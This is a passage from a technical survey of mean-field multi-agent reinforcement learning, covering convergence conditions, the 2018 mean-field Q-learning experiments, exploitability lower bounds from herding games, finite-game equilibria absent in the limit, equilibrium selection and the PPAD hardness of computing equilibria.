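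Some simple games satisfy the last condition. On the 3 × 3 grid, "everybody up" gives every agent the maximum of 2, so it is a global optimum. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma with more than four players, universal defection is a saddle point because a defector only benefits when others start to cooperate.

The two-road congestion game from the section on competing agents fails the condition for any N above two. Each player does best when alone on the better road, which is impossible for all of them at once, so there is no global optimum. There is also no saddle point, because in every equilibrium the others can hurt some player by crowding onto the road it uses more often. The theorem therefore does not cover a basic model of traffic, which is one of the most common applications of mean-field methods.

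The condition comes from an earlier algorithm, Nash Q-learning, which computes an equilibrium of the stage game at every update. Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave a counterexample to a lemma in the algorithm's original convergence proof and proposed stronger assumptions. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) then proved convergence under restrictions on the stage games. In its experiments on two small grid games that violate these restrictions, the algorithm still converged consistently in one. Yang and colleagues also found the condition unnecessary in their experiments. But *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* reports that Zinkevich and co-authors showed in 2006 that value-based methods of this kind cannot compute stationary equilibria in general, so no proof can simply drop the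 condition.

The proof also has a gap concerning the temperature T. One step assumes that T is above K/2, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the Q-function, to show that repeated responses to the mean action settle at a unique point, but the theorem requires T to fall to zero. On the 3 × 3 grid with the true values, uniqueness fails once T is below 2. At T = 1, the share of agents choosing "up" can stay at about 98% or at about 2%. Both outcomes give the same rewards here, so the lack of uniqueness is harmless, but in other games their values could differ.

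Finally, the theorem has no error term for the averaging. Its proof treats the mean-field values as converging to the exact Nash values, although the derivation of the method drops a remainder. Unlike the bounds in the earlier sections, the theorem gives no estimate of accuracy as a function of N.

### The 2018 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested a Q-learning version (MF-Q) and an actor-critic version (MF-AC), which trains a separate network for the policy.

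The Gaussian squeeze task has 100, 500 or 1,000 agents, each of which picks a whole number from 0 to 9. Their shared score is x exp(−(x − 400)²/200²), where x is the sum of their numbers. The baselines were independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions with a record of high rewards, and an actor-critic method with a shared critic. All methods did well with 100 agents, but only the two mean-field methods learned a good allocation with 500 and 1,000.

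The 100-agent case was easy because agents choosing uniformly at random give an x of about 450, close to the best value of 445, and an expected score of 98% of the maximum. With 500 agents, random choices give a sum of about 2,250 and a score of practically zero, so a learner gets almost no signal until the group has moved most of the way to the target. An agent's own action and the mean action of the others determine the score exactly, but the score is not an average of pairwise terms. The success of the mean-field methods therefore supports using the mean action as an input, but not the pairwise assumption.

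**Ising model.** In this model of magnetism, 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid point up or down, and each receives a higher reward for agreeing with its neighbours. MF-Q reproduced the degree of alignment found by a standard physics simulation over a range of temperatures, including the loss of order near a temperature of 1.2. Of the three tests, only this one had an independent reference solution. However, the reward is proportional to the agent's own direction times its neighbours' average direction, so replacing the neighbours by their average causes no error, and the test checks only the learning procedure and not the approximation.

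In the battle game, two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. Each method trained for 2,000 rounds of self-play, and the methods then played each other in another 2,000 rounds. MF-Q beat independent Q-learning and both actor-critic methods. Independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as access to the mean action. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256. Win rates against these opponents do not measure how much a single agent could gain by deviating.

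### What later work kept and changed

The pairwise formula is still in use, for example as the starting point of *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Most changes concern which average is used and how agents obtain it.

*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) uses one mean action for each type of agent. If half of the neighbours always attack and half always retreat, treating the two groups as separate types describes every neighbour exactly, whereas a single average describes none of them. The paper's error bound depends on how far agents deviate from the average of their type and, like the original bound, does not shrink with N.

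Other variants handle agents that cannot see all their neighbours. One approach keeps a probability distribution over the unknown mean action. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) instead trains a network to estimate which neighbours matter most.

The mean action also creates a timing problem, because it depends on the agents' choices, which in turn depend on it. Yang and colleagues break this circle by using the previous mean action. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that this can delay agents' reactions. For example, if drivers choosing between two roads all avoid the one that was crowded yesterday, they crowd the other one today.

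In *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2022), Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues have each agent train its own network to predict the current mean action from local observations. The Q-learning version of this method earned more reward than MF-Q in a battle between teams of 25 and in a contest among 30 agents for limited food. When 20 tigers had to cooperate to catch deer, MF-Q nearly matched it in training. The paper's explanation is that outdated information does less harm when the other agents are trying to help.

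When some agents are idle, as taxis are while carrying passengers, there is no current mean action. According to *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, substituting each idle agent's last action creates a bias that persists however large N is. The paper instead uses the distribution of agents over states, which is defined at every step regardless of which agents act. This restores the limit of infinitely many agents and gives an exploitability bound of order 1/√N, provided that a monotonicity condition holds and transitions depend only weakly on the population.

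## Games in which small fluctuations grow

When the population update map is expansive (L above 1), the upper bound on exploitability grows exponentially with the horizon H, but the true error may grow more slowly. In the two-road congestion game, for example, the same method of proof gives a bound more than 50 times the true error. Yardim and colleagues therefore also proved lower bounds. They constructed games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions and a unique mean-field equilibrium, where a player can gain a great deal by deviating from the equilibrium unless the number of players N is exponential in H.

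### An unstable even split

The finite-horizon game has two sides, left and right, and two actions, A and B. Each agent starts on either side with probability 1/2. The game then proceeds in rounds of two steps.

1. Each agent chooses A or B and moves to a state that records its side and its choice. There are four such states, so the game has six in total.
2. Each agent receives a reward and then moves to a new side at random. If a share x of the population was on the left, every agent goes left with probability ω(x), whatever its own side and action.

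The function ω is steep around one half:

ω(x) = 1/2 + 8(x − 1/2) for x between 43.75% and 56.25%.

Below this range ω is 0, and above it ω is 1. An even split is a fixed point, because ω(1/2) = 1/2. But if 51% of the agents are on the left, each agent goes left next time with probability 58%.

Action A gives a reward equal to the share of the population on the agent's own side divided by the larger of the two sides' shares. Action B gives the other side's share divided by the same number. A is therefore better when the agent's own side is the more crowded one, and B is better when it is less crowded. Both rewards are 1 at an even split. If everybody is on the same side, A gives 1 and B gives 0.

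Two small bonuses make the equilibrium unique. The first, of weight α, rewards agents for choosing the action that fewer agents on their side have chosen, so in equilibrium they must choose A and B equally often. The second, β, determines which action agents choose at the second step, where actions have no other effect. Both bonuses can be tiny, and the numbers below exclude them unless otherwise stated.

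In an infinite population, the split is exactly even in every round. Both actions then give a reward of 1, and choosing at random is the equilibrium. Each agent receives 1 per round, or H/2 in total.

### A million players

With a million players, the number who start on the left has a standard deviation of 500. Suppose 500,500 start there. The table shows the expected share on the left in each round, along with the average rewards of a player who chooses at random and one who always chooses A.

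| Round | Share on the left | Choosing at random | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50.4% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 5 and later | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each round also adds sampling noise of up to about 500 players, but this soon becomes small compared with the imbalance. After four rounds everybody is on the left, and they stay together from then on. If 499,500 players had started on the left, everybody would have ended up on the right. No policy can prevent this herding, because actions do not affect which side players move to.

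Over 20 steps, the mean-field model predicts a total reward of 10, but players who follow the equilibrium policy earn about 6.6. A single player who deviates by always choosing A earns about 9.8 and does not need to observe the crowd to do so. The exploitability is therefore about 3.2.

A larger population only delays the herding. Multiplying N by 64 makes the initial relative imbalance eight times smaller, which adds one round before the players herd. A trillion players herd after about seven rounds instead of four. For any fixed horizon, the upper bound guarantees that exploitability goes to zero as N grows, but the N needed to make it small grows exponentially with the horizon.

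### The proof and its constants

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a growth factor of 5 per round instead of 8, which leaves a margin for sampling noise.

- With probability at least 1/10, the initial share on the left differs from one half by at least 1/(2√N). (For large N the true probability is about 0.32.)
- If the imbalance is 5^k/(2√N), the next one is eight times as large on average. It can fall short of five times as large only if the noise exceeds 3 × 5^k/(2√N), which has probability at most 2 exp(−4.5 × 25^k). This is 2.2% for k = 0 and negligible for larger k.
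- With probability at least 9/100, therefore, the imbalance grows at least fivefold every round until it reaches its maximum.

For a million players, a factor of 5 takes log₅(1,000), or about 4.3, rounds to turn the initial imbalance into a large one.

Let T be the number of rounds until everybody is on the same side. A player who always chooses A earns at least 1/2 per round on average before that and 1 afterwards. A player who follows the equilibrium policy earns at most 1 per round before and 1/2 on average afterwards. With H/2 rounds in total, the difference is at least

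H/4 − E[T].

Yardim and colleagues prove that E[T] is at most 23 + (5/9) log₅ N. If N is at most 2^H, the logarithmic term is at most 0.239H, which is slightly less than H/4, so the exploitability is at least 0.0107H minus a constant. This proves the theorem that exploitability grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H.

These constants are too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. The final bound in the appendix, H/4 − 24 − (5/9) log₅ N, is positive for a million players only if H is above 115, and for 2^H players only if H is above about 2,240. The constant is large because the proof relies on only one round in 20 to produce a usable imbalance. The actual mean of T for a million players is about 4, so exploitability is already large at 20 steps.

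### A better policy for the same game

Yardim and colleagues add that a different policy, which chooses A on either side at every time step, does well in their game when H is large. Its exploitability per time step is at most of order (log N)/H. Once everybody is on the same side, nobody can gain by switching to B. Before that, a player can gain at most the small bonus α per round.

In the limit game, "always A" is nearly an equilibrium, with an exploitability of α per round. If α is 0.001 and there are 20 steps, its exploitability is 0.01 in the limit and less among a million players. The exact equilibrium has exploitability 0 in the limit and 3.2 among a million players. Nothing in the objective of minimising exploitability in the limit therefore favours "always A", which is slightly worse than the exact equilibrium by that measure but much better in the finite game.

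### How many players are enough

The upper bound requires N to grow like L^(2H), up to factors polynomial in H, and the lower bound is 2^H. Yardim and colleagues state that a more complicated example raises the lower bound to nearly κ^H, where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities, but they do not give the construction. In the six-state game, κ and L are both 8 for the distributions that can occur. The values below are calculated with all constants set to 1 and without polynomial factors.

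| | Growth | H = 10 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound in the theorem | 2^H | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Players the six-state game really needs | 8^H | 1.1 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Upper bound for L = 8 | 8^(2H) | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^36 |

The gap between 8^H and 8^(2H) exists because the imbalance grows only every second step. At the other steps, agents merely record their actions.

A simpler game without the recording states closes this gap. At every step, agents go left with probability ω(x), where ω now has slope L around one half. The rewards for both actions are 1 − β times those in the previous game, and action B earns an additional β. In the limit the split is always even, so B earns 1 and A earns 1 − β, and the only equilibrium is to choose B at every step. With N players, herding takes about log_L √N steps. After that, B earns β and A earns 1 − β, so a player who switches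 to A gains almost 1 per step if β is small. The equilibrium policy's exploitability is therefore proportional to H unless N grows almost as fast as L^(2H). This shows that the exponential part of the upper bound is correct in the worst case, and only the polynomial factors could still be improved.

Later papers have tended to limit the exponential factor by assumption. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which presents a method for training thousands of agents from recorded data, gives an exploitability bound that grows only like H², because one of its assumptions keeps the exponential factor below a fixed constant. A condition such as L ≤ 1 + c/H would do this, since (1 + c/H)^H is at most e^c, but it allows hardly any amplification per step when the horizon is long. The bound in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* requires weak dependence on the population, which the paper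 describes as the regime where mean-field models are appropriate.

### Discounting only helps impatient players

Discounting often doesn't solve the problem, even though it reduces the weight of late errors. Yardim and colleagues show this with their second lower bound, which applies to stationary discounted games.

The stationary game uses the same six states, but half of the population is at each of the two steps at any time. The direction of movement is also reversed, so that agents tend to go to the less crowded side. This makes the even split the only stationary one, whereas "everybody left" and "everybody right" would also be stationary under the original rule. The slope of ω is now 3, so agents overreact. If 51% are on the left in one round, 53% are on the right in the next, and the imbalance keeps growing as it changes sides.

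The proof uses a growth factor of 2 per round. Herding then takes log₂ √N rounds, which is log₂ N steps. By that time, the discount factor has reduced the weight of rewards to

γ^(log₂ N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

A player who always chooses A gains a constant times this amount. If γ is above 1/√2 (about 0.71), the gain shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

| γ | Exponent of 1/N | Increase in N that halves the bound |
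|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 96 times |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | about 11,700 times |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | about 6 × 10^20 times |

If players care about their long-run average reward, the error does not vanish as the population grows. Any finite population eventually herds, and from then on the equilibrium policy loses half a unit of reward in every round.

In the proof, the bonus α shrinks exponentially with N, so the game is different for each N. A fixed small α also gives the same rate, because when the others choose at random, the bonus has the same expected value for both actions and the deviating player doesn't lose any of it.

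The exponent can also be worse than the proved one. In the two-state game without the bonus β, choosing at random is one of many equilibria. Herding takes log_L √N steps, so the exploitability of that equilibrium is of order N^(−ln(1/γ) / (2 ln L)). This matches the exponent in the upper bound for cooperating agents with strong amplification, and the argument behind that bound also works for competing agents. For γ = 0.9 and L = 3, the exponent is about 0.05, so halving the error takes nearly two million times as many players.

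### When errors stay small

Several conditions rule out exponential errors. The simplest is that transitions do not depend on the population, so L is at most 1. Yardim and colleagues call this the typical assumption in finite-horizon work. It covers pedestrians who dislike crowded places but can always walk where they want, for example, and even games with strong rewards for joining the crowd. Agents who follow a decentralised policy don't react to chance fluctuations in the crowd, so only the transition probabilities can amplify them.

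If transitions do depend on the population, a non-expansive Γ is enough. A short horizon also helps when L is only slightly above 1. The factor L^(2H) is about 7 for L = 1.01 and H = 100, about 14,000 for L = 1.1 and H = 50, and about 190 million for L = 1.1 and H = 100.

However, the approximation can still be good when L is above 1, because L measures the worst stretching anywhere, while the actual error depends on the path that the mean field takes. In the six-state game, the mean field stays at an unstable point for the whole horizon only because the two sides are exactly symmetric. If each agent instead starts on the left with probability 0.51, L is still 8, but the share on the left in the limit is 58% in the second round and 100% in the third. A million real players do practically the same, since their initial sampling error of 0.05 percentage points is small compared with the one-point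 lead.

Amplification can also be temporary. Suppose everybody socialises in the epidemic model from the first section and the outbreak starts at 1% infected. A small difference in the initial infected share grows about 24-fold in nine steps. It then shrinks as the infected share approaches 75%, and after 20 steps it is about a hundredth of its original size. By comparison, the worst-case growth factor for 20 steps is 1.6^20, or about 12,000.

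*A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) gives a general condition for populations that follow fixed rules. If all paths lead to a single distribution and nearby paths approach it exponentially fast, the error of the mean-field approximation stays bounded for all time. In the paper's example without exponential convergence, even a refined approximation with a correction of order 1/N broke down after about 7 steps with 10 agents and about 12 steps with 30. In a game, the condition has to hold only under the equilibrium policy, not under every policy, so it is weaker in that respect than a bound on L.

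The epidemic doesn't quite satisfy the condition, because a population with no infection stays healthy. The number of people infected at the start therefore matters. *On the emergence of random initial conditions in fluid limits* (2015) analyses populations that grow from a few individuals towards a level proportional to a large number K. With one founder, chance events among its first descendants still affect the population's size after a time proportional to log K, when it has grown to the order of K. A deterministic model then works only if it starts from a random value. With K^a founders, where 0 < a < 1, the early randomness averages out. By the same reasoning, a mean-field model can describe an epidemic that starts with 1% of a large city infected, but not one that starts with a single infected traveller, however large the city is.

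Statistical physics has a related exception. For systems with long-range interactions, the mean-field approximation usually becomes exact as N grows. But near the phase-transition temperature, fluctuations become very large and the approximation fails. *The Brownian Mean Field model* (2013) shows this for one such system.

Errors thus keep growing exponentially only if the crowd strongly affects individual transitions and the mean field stays near a tipping point. Many standard models of congestion and crowd movement lack this feedback, and simple models of contagion or word of mouth usually amplify errors only temporarily. Both conditions are most likely to hold in symmetric models of competition. If new users tend to join the larger of two equally good messaging services, a mean-field model that starts with equal shares predicts that they stay equal, but in a real market one service takes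 over. Errors can also grow when agents avoid crowds, as the stationary counterexample shows. For instance, drivers who react strongly to outdated traffic reports can overshoot by more each time.

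## Equilibria of the finite game that the limit misses

The error bounds for competing agents do not settle whether the equilibria of N-player games approach mean-field equilibria as N grows. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show that they need not.

### Cooperation under threat

In each round, every player cooperates or defects. If a share c of the players cooperates, a cooperator receives 2c and a defector receives 2c + 1. Each player therefore receives 1 if all defect and 2 if all cooperate. The game never ends, and players discount future rewards by a factor γ per round. Multiplying discounted totals by 1 − γ makes them comparable with the reward of a single round.

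Suppose each player cooperates as long as everybody has always cooperated, and defects forever after the first defection. Following this strategy yields 2. In a large group, a player who defects gets almost 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of

3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ.

This is no better than 2 if γ is at least 1/2. Doncel and colleagues say only that γ must be large enough, but their payoffs imply an exact threshold of (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)) for N players. The threshold is 0.495 for 100 players and approaches 1/2 from below as N grows, so a discount factor of 1/2 or more sustains cooperation in a group of any finite size.

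In the limit, a single defector leaves the share of cooperators at exactly 1, so nobody reacts and the defector gets 3 in every round. Universal cooperation is therefore not a mean-field equilibrium. The only mean-field equilibrium is universal defection, which gives each player a reward of 1, while the cooperative equilibrium of the finite game gives 2 however large N is.

The finite game has many other equilibria. If players agree to defect for k rounds before they start cooperating, each receives 1 + γ^k. With γ = 0.9, this is 1.59 for k = 5 and 1.35 for k = 10. These are instances of the folk theorem for repeated games, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any jointly achievable reward that exceeds the equilibrium reward of the one-round game. No strategy built on retaliation remains an equilibrium in the limit.

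Doncel and colleagues also study a continuous-time version, in which each player reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average once per unit of time. The payoffs are now costs: 1 + 2d for a cooperator and 2d for a defector, where d is the share of defectors. Costs at time t have weight e^(−βt). The total cost of permanent cooperation is 1/β. After a defection, the others switch gradually, so that d is about 1 − e^(−t), and the defector's total cost is at least 2/(β(β + 1)). Retaliation therefore deters defection in large groups if β is below 1. For β = 0.5, the total is 2 for cooperating and at least 2.67 for defecting. At β = 2, the punishment comes too late to have much effect.

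A known last round removes cooperation from this game. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everybody defects in it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a known last round does not guarantee convergence in general. Doncel and colleagues add a third action, "punish", which gives the one-round game two equilibria. In one, everybody defects at a cost of 2 each, and in the other, everybody punishes at a cost of 3 each. If everybody cooperates, the cost is 1 each, and a player who defects against cooperators has a cost of 0.

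In a three-round version, the players cooperate once and then defect twice, but if anybody defects in the first round, they all punish twice instead. Following the plan costs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, while an early defection costs 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so the plan is an equilibrium for large finite groups. In the limit, no one notices the early defection, so it costs only 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 and the plan is no longer an equilibrium. Every mean-field equilibrium costs at least 6.

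### Strategies that cannot retaliate

Retaliation requires players to observe the population. Doncel and colleagues prove convergence for what they call local strategies, which are the decentralised policies of the earlier sections. Suppose that for each N the players use a local strategy, that no player can gain more than ε_N by switching to another local strategy, and that ε_N goes to zero. If transition rates are Lipschitz in the distribution and costs are continuous, then these strategies have convergent subsequences, and every such subsequence converges to a mean-field equilibrium.

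The proof uses the closeness of finite and limit costs in the opposite direction from the error bounds. The N-player cost converges to the limit cost uniformly over all local strategies, and the limit cost is continuous in the strategies. Any deviation that was profitable in the limit would therefore already be profitable for large N. Strategies converge here in the sense of averages over time, so strategies that alternate ever faster between two actions converge to one that chooses each action half of the time.

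Players who see the population can still retaliate too slowly to deter defection if they react smoothly. The trigger strategy is discontinuous, since a change of 1/N in the share of cooperators switches everybody from cooperation to defection. Suppose instead that players in the continuous-time game defect with probability 10d, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the share of defectors. One defector then leads others to defect, and they lead more to do so. At β = 0.5, the cost of cooperating is 2. The cost of defecting is roughly 2.5 in a group of 100 but only about 1.5 in a group of a million, because defection takes longer to spread. The delay grows like log N, so for any fixed steepness of response, defecting has the lower cost in a large enough group.

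### Noise hides a deviator

The trigger strategy also depends on perfect observation. If 1% of intended cooperations turn into defections by accident, 100 players get through a round without a defection 37% of the time, and 10,000 players almost never do. Punishing only when defections exceed some tolerated number doesn't help, because with 10,000 players the number of accidents varies by about 10 from round to round, which is too much for one deliberate defector to be noticeable.

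Players who can tell each other apart could instead check each individual's history. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game*, allows this by studying closed-loop strategies, which may depend on the players' states and here on the entire history of everyone's positions. Each player moves through continuous space with a velocity that depends on its action, plus independent random motion. The horizon is finite, velocities and rewards are bounded and continuous, and a convexity condition holds. The paper proves that, for any sequence of approximate N-player equilibria whose error goes to zero, the population's path has limits, and every limit is a mean-field equilibrium in a slightly extended sense.

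To see why individual testing fails, suppose players should have no drift, but one deviates by drifting at speed 1. Each player's random motion has variance 1 per unit of time. After time T, drift has moved the deviator a distance T, while random motion typically moves a player about √T. The others want to catch the deviator, but with at most a 5% chance of accusing anyone when all N players are innocent. The table gives their probability of catching the deviator from its final position.

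| Players | T = 1 | T = 25 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 72% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 37% | almost 100% |

For a fixed horizon, more players mean more chances of a false alarm, so the test must become stricter, and with enough players it misses nearly every deviator.

Lacker's proof covers every possible way of reacting. Let ζ_k be the likelihood ratio of the observed history, comparing the case in which player k deviates with the case in which it does not. Each ζ_k has mean 1. Because the players' random motions are independent, the ratios for different players are uncorrelated, and the variance of their average is of order 1/N. If a deviation changes the velocity by at most B, this variance is at most

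(e^(B²T) − 1) / N.

Its square root bounds how much one player's deviation changes the probability of any event in the crowd, averaged over players. With B = 1, T = 1 and 10,000 players, the bound is 1.3 percentage points. A few players may still be influential, for example if everybody imitates player 1. But a system of threats needs nearly every player's deviation to have consequences, and the bound rules this out for large N.

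### Long horizons bring the threats back

At T = 10, the same bound exceeds 100% for 10,000 players, so it gives no guarantee. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2019), in *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games*, study an infinite-horizon game in which players care only about their long-run average cost. Players again move with independent noise and see each other's past positions. Each player's cost depends on its own position and velocity, plus a shared term F that depends only on where the others are.

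No individual can influence F in the limit, so everybody minimises its private cost, and the mean-field equilibrium is unique. The finite games nevertheless have equilibria whose costs converge to any chosen value from the social optimum up to, but not including,

(lowest possible private cost) + (highest possible F).

Unless F is constant, this is a whole interval of costs, and the mean-field equilibrium is never the cheapest point in it.

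A simplified example with three districts shows the size of the effect. Each player has a cost of 0 for being in A and 0.2 for being in B or C. Added to this is a shared cost, equal to 0.5 times the fraction of the other players in A plus the fraction in C. In the mean-field equilibrium, everybody is in A and has a cost of 0.5. If everybody were in B, each player's cost would be 0.2. The others can hurt a player most by moving to C, which raises that player's cost to at least 1. Under the theorem's formula, any average cost from 0.2 to just below 1 is therefore possible.

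The equilibrium strategies start with a target distribution that has the desired cost. After a waiting period, players check how closely the fraction of time each player has spent in each place matches the target. If anyone is off by more than a small tolerance, they all switch permanently to a distribution with a very high F. A deviator who stays within the tolerance reduces their cost by almost nothing, and one who exceeds it faces the penalty forever. The waiting period must get longer as N grows to keep false alarms rare, but its length doesn't affect the long-run average cost.

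Carrying out these threats can hurt the punishers. In the three-district example, each punisher in C loses 1.2 and would lose only 1 by returning to A. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require that players would want to punish, so some of these equilibria may be implausible forecasts. The threats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are more convincing, because defecting against defectors is in the punishers' own interest.

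Noise must also hide players' actions to preserve the mean-field prediction. Cardaliaguet and Rainer point out that Lacker's result cannot extend to players who observe each other's actions directly, because such players can identify a deviator at once.

| What players observe | Noise | Horizon | Limits of finite-game equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own state and time | Any | Finite or discounted | Mean-field equilibria only |
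| Population, with actions visible in the states | None in the example | Discounted, or finite with a second one-round equilibrium | Others too |
| Everybody's past positions | Independent, on every player | Finite | Mean-field equilibria only, in the extended sense |
| Everybody's past positions | Independent, on every player | Long-run average | A range of costs |

Cardaliaguet and Rainer's strategies use memory. Whether long-run equilibria converge when players react only to current positions was an open problem in 2019.

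### When the limit has several equilibria

Convergence to "a mean-field equilibrium" is a weak forecast if there are several. The standard condition for uniqueness is monotonicity, which also appears in many convergence proofs for learning algorithms. For a reward r(s, μ), it says that

Σ_s (r(s, μ) − r(s, μ′)) (μ(s) − μ′(s)) ≤ 0

for any two distributions. States become less attractive, in aggregate, where the population increases.

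Uniqueness has a short proof when transitions do not depend on the population and action costs enter the reward separately from the population. Suppose two equilibria have different population paths. Each equilibrium's policy does at least as well as the other's against its own path. Adding these two inequalities cancels the action costs and shows that the sum above, added up over time, is at least zero. Strict monotonicity makes this total negative, so the paths cannot differ. When agents prefer to join the majority, the sum has the opposite sign and the argument fails.

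Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, solved such a game completely. Each player is on the left or the right and can switch sides at a rate a, at a cost of a²/2 per unit of time. At time T, players on the right receive m and players on the left receive −m, where m is the share on the right minus the share on the left. If m starts at m₀, its final value M in a mean-field equilibrium satisfies

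T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M = m₀.

For T = 2 this reduces to 4M³ − 3M = m₀. If the population starts evenly split (m₀ = 0), the solutions are M = 0 and M = ±0.866. Either nobody moves, or 93% of the population ends up on one side because everybody expects it to. When T is at most 1/2, there is too little time for such expectations to become self-fulfilling, and only the even split remains.

The finite game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for each N when players can react to everybody's current state. In this equilibrium, a player on the majority side never switches, so the side that leads at the start keeps its lead. The table shows the three mean-field equilibria for T = 2 when 55% of the population starts on the right.

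| Final share on the right | Potential | Limit of the finite game? |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | −0.206 | Yes |
| 48% | 0.002 | No |
| 8% | −0.142 | No |

The potential is the population's total switching cost minus M²/2. Cecchin and colleagues proved that the finite game selects the equilibrium with the lowest potential unless the start is exactly even. The players' paths converge to it at a rate of 1/√N, with a constant that grows without bound as the start approaches an even split. If 100 players each start on the right with probability 0.55, the left side has the initial majority about 13% of the time, and the game then selects the left equilibrium. With 10,000 players this practically never happens.

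In simulations by Cecchin and colleagues, the finite game reaches each of the two lopsided outcomes with probability 1/2 from an even start. Its limit is then random, even though the players face no common shock. Lacker's extended equilibria allow a random mean field, with each player responding optimally to what it has seen of the mean field so far.

### What is known about selection

Proofs exist for several special classes of games, but they do not all give the same selection rule. Cecchin and colleagues describe two of these results. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom studied games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which adding common noise makes the equilibrium unique. As this noise goes to zero, two equilibria remain, each with probability 1/2, and the N-player game selects the same two. Neither has the lowest cost for the representative player, so a forecaster cannot assume that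 a large group will coordinate on the best equilibrium. In a game about when to stop, Nutz, San Martin and Tan sorted the mean-field equilibria into those that are always limits of N-player equilibria, those that may be, and those that cannot be.

In 2026, Guo and Laurière still described the convergence of finite-game equilibria in discrete time as less explored, and referred readers to Doncel and colleagues. The theory for continuous time is larger, but Lacker left open which of the extended equilibria can arise as limits when players observe each other.

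Which mean-field equilibria are selected also depends on requiring the N players to optimize exactly. Lacker proved, under an additional Lipschitz condition on the velocities, that every ordinary mean-field equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of approximate N-player equilibria. The equilibria that exact optimality excludes are therefore limits of the finite game if players may fall short of optimal by a small ε.

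### A valid equilibrium and a wrong forecast

Suppose 100 players in the two-sided game start on random sides and all stay put, so the split is roughly even. No decentralised deviation gains anything, because the others' average position is zero in expectation. Even a player who watches everybody gains at most about 0.02 by moving to the larger side, and with 10,000 players this falls to 0.0002. Staying put is therefore an excellent solution by the standards of the error bounds, but in the exact equilibrium of the finite game, a large group ends up with about 93% of its members on one side.

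Training usually stops at an approximate equilibrium, so knowing the exact equilibria is not enough to predict what a finite group of learning agents would do. If their policies use only time and their own state, agents who begin by staying put have no incentive to change. If the agents also see the current majority, each has a small incentive to join it, and every agent who joins strengthens the incentive for the rest. Likewise, agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn to retaliate only if their policies take past behaviour as an input. Low exploitability in the N-player game does not show which of these outcomes to expect, so a forecast also has to specify what the agents observe and remember, and how they start.

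## Why computing a mean-field equilibrium can be hard

Replacing N agents with an infinite population is worthwhile only if the limit problem is easier to solve than the original N-player game. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of an N-player game with discounted rewards is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. According to *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), the problem is this hard even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2.

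Yardim and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, computing a mean-field equilibrium is also among the hardest problems in PPAD. This holds even though the mean-field limit removes N from the problem and Guo and Laurière present it as a tractable way to analyse approximate equilibria.

### Problems that always have a solution

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the input. P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. In many hard problems, the task is to decide whether a solution exists, such as a school timetable without clashes. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, and the task is to find one. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, lists market equilibria and envy-free divisions of a cake as examples besides Nash equilibria.

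End of the Line, the problem that defines PPAD, concerns a network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. Such a node must exist because a path from the known start can never return to a node it has visited, which would need an extra incoming link, so the path has to end somewhere. The input is two short programs that compute the next and previous nodes, rather than a list of all the nodes. If node names have 100 bits, there can be 2^100 nodes, and following the line at a billion nodes per second could take 40 trillion years.

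Finding fixed points leads to the same kind of search. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a set such as a triangle into itself leaves at least one point in place, which can be proved by following such a line through a fine grid. For each policy, the population update map Γ continuously maps the set of distributions into itself, so at least one distribution stays unchanged. A similar argument proves that mean-field equilibria exist, but it gives no quick way to find them.

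A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class.

### Evidence that PPAD is hard

As of November 2026, nobody had proved that PPAD differs from P. A proof would also settle whether P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P and NP were equal, PPAD problems would be quick to solve too.

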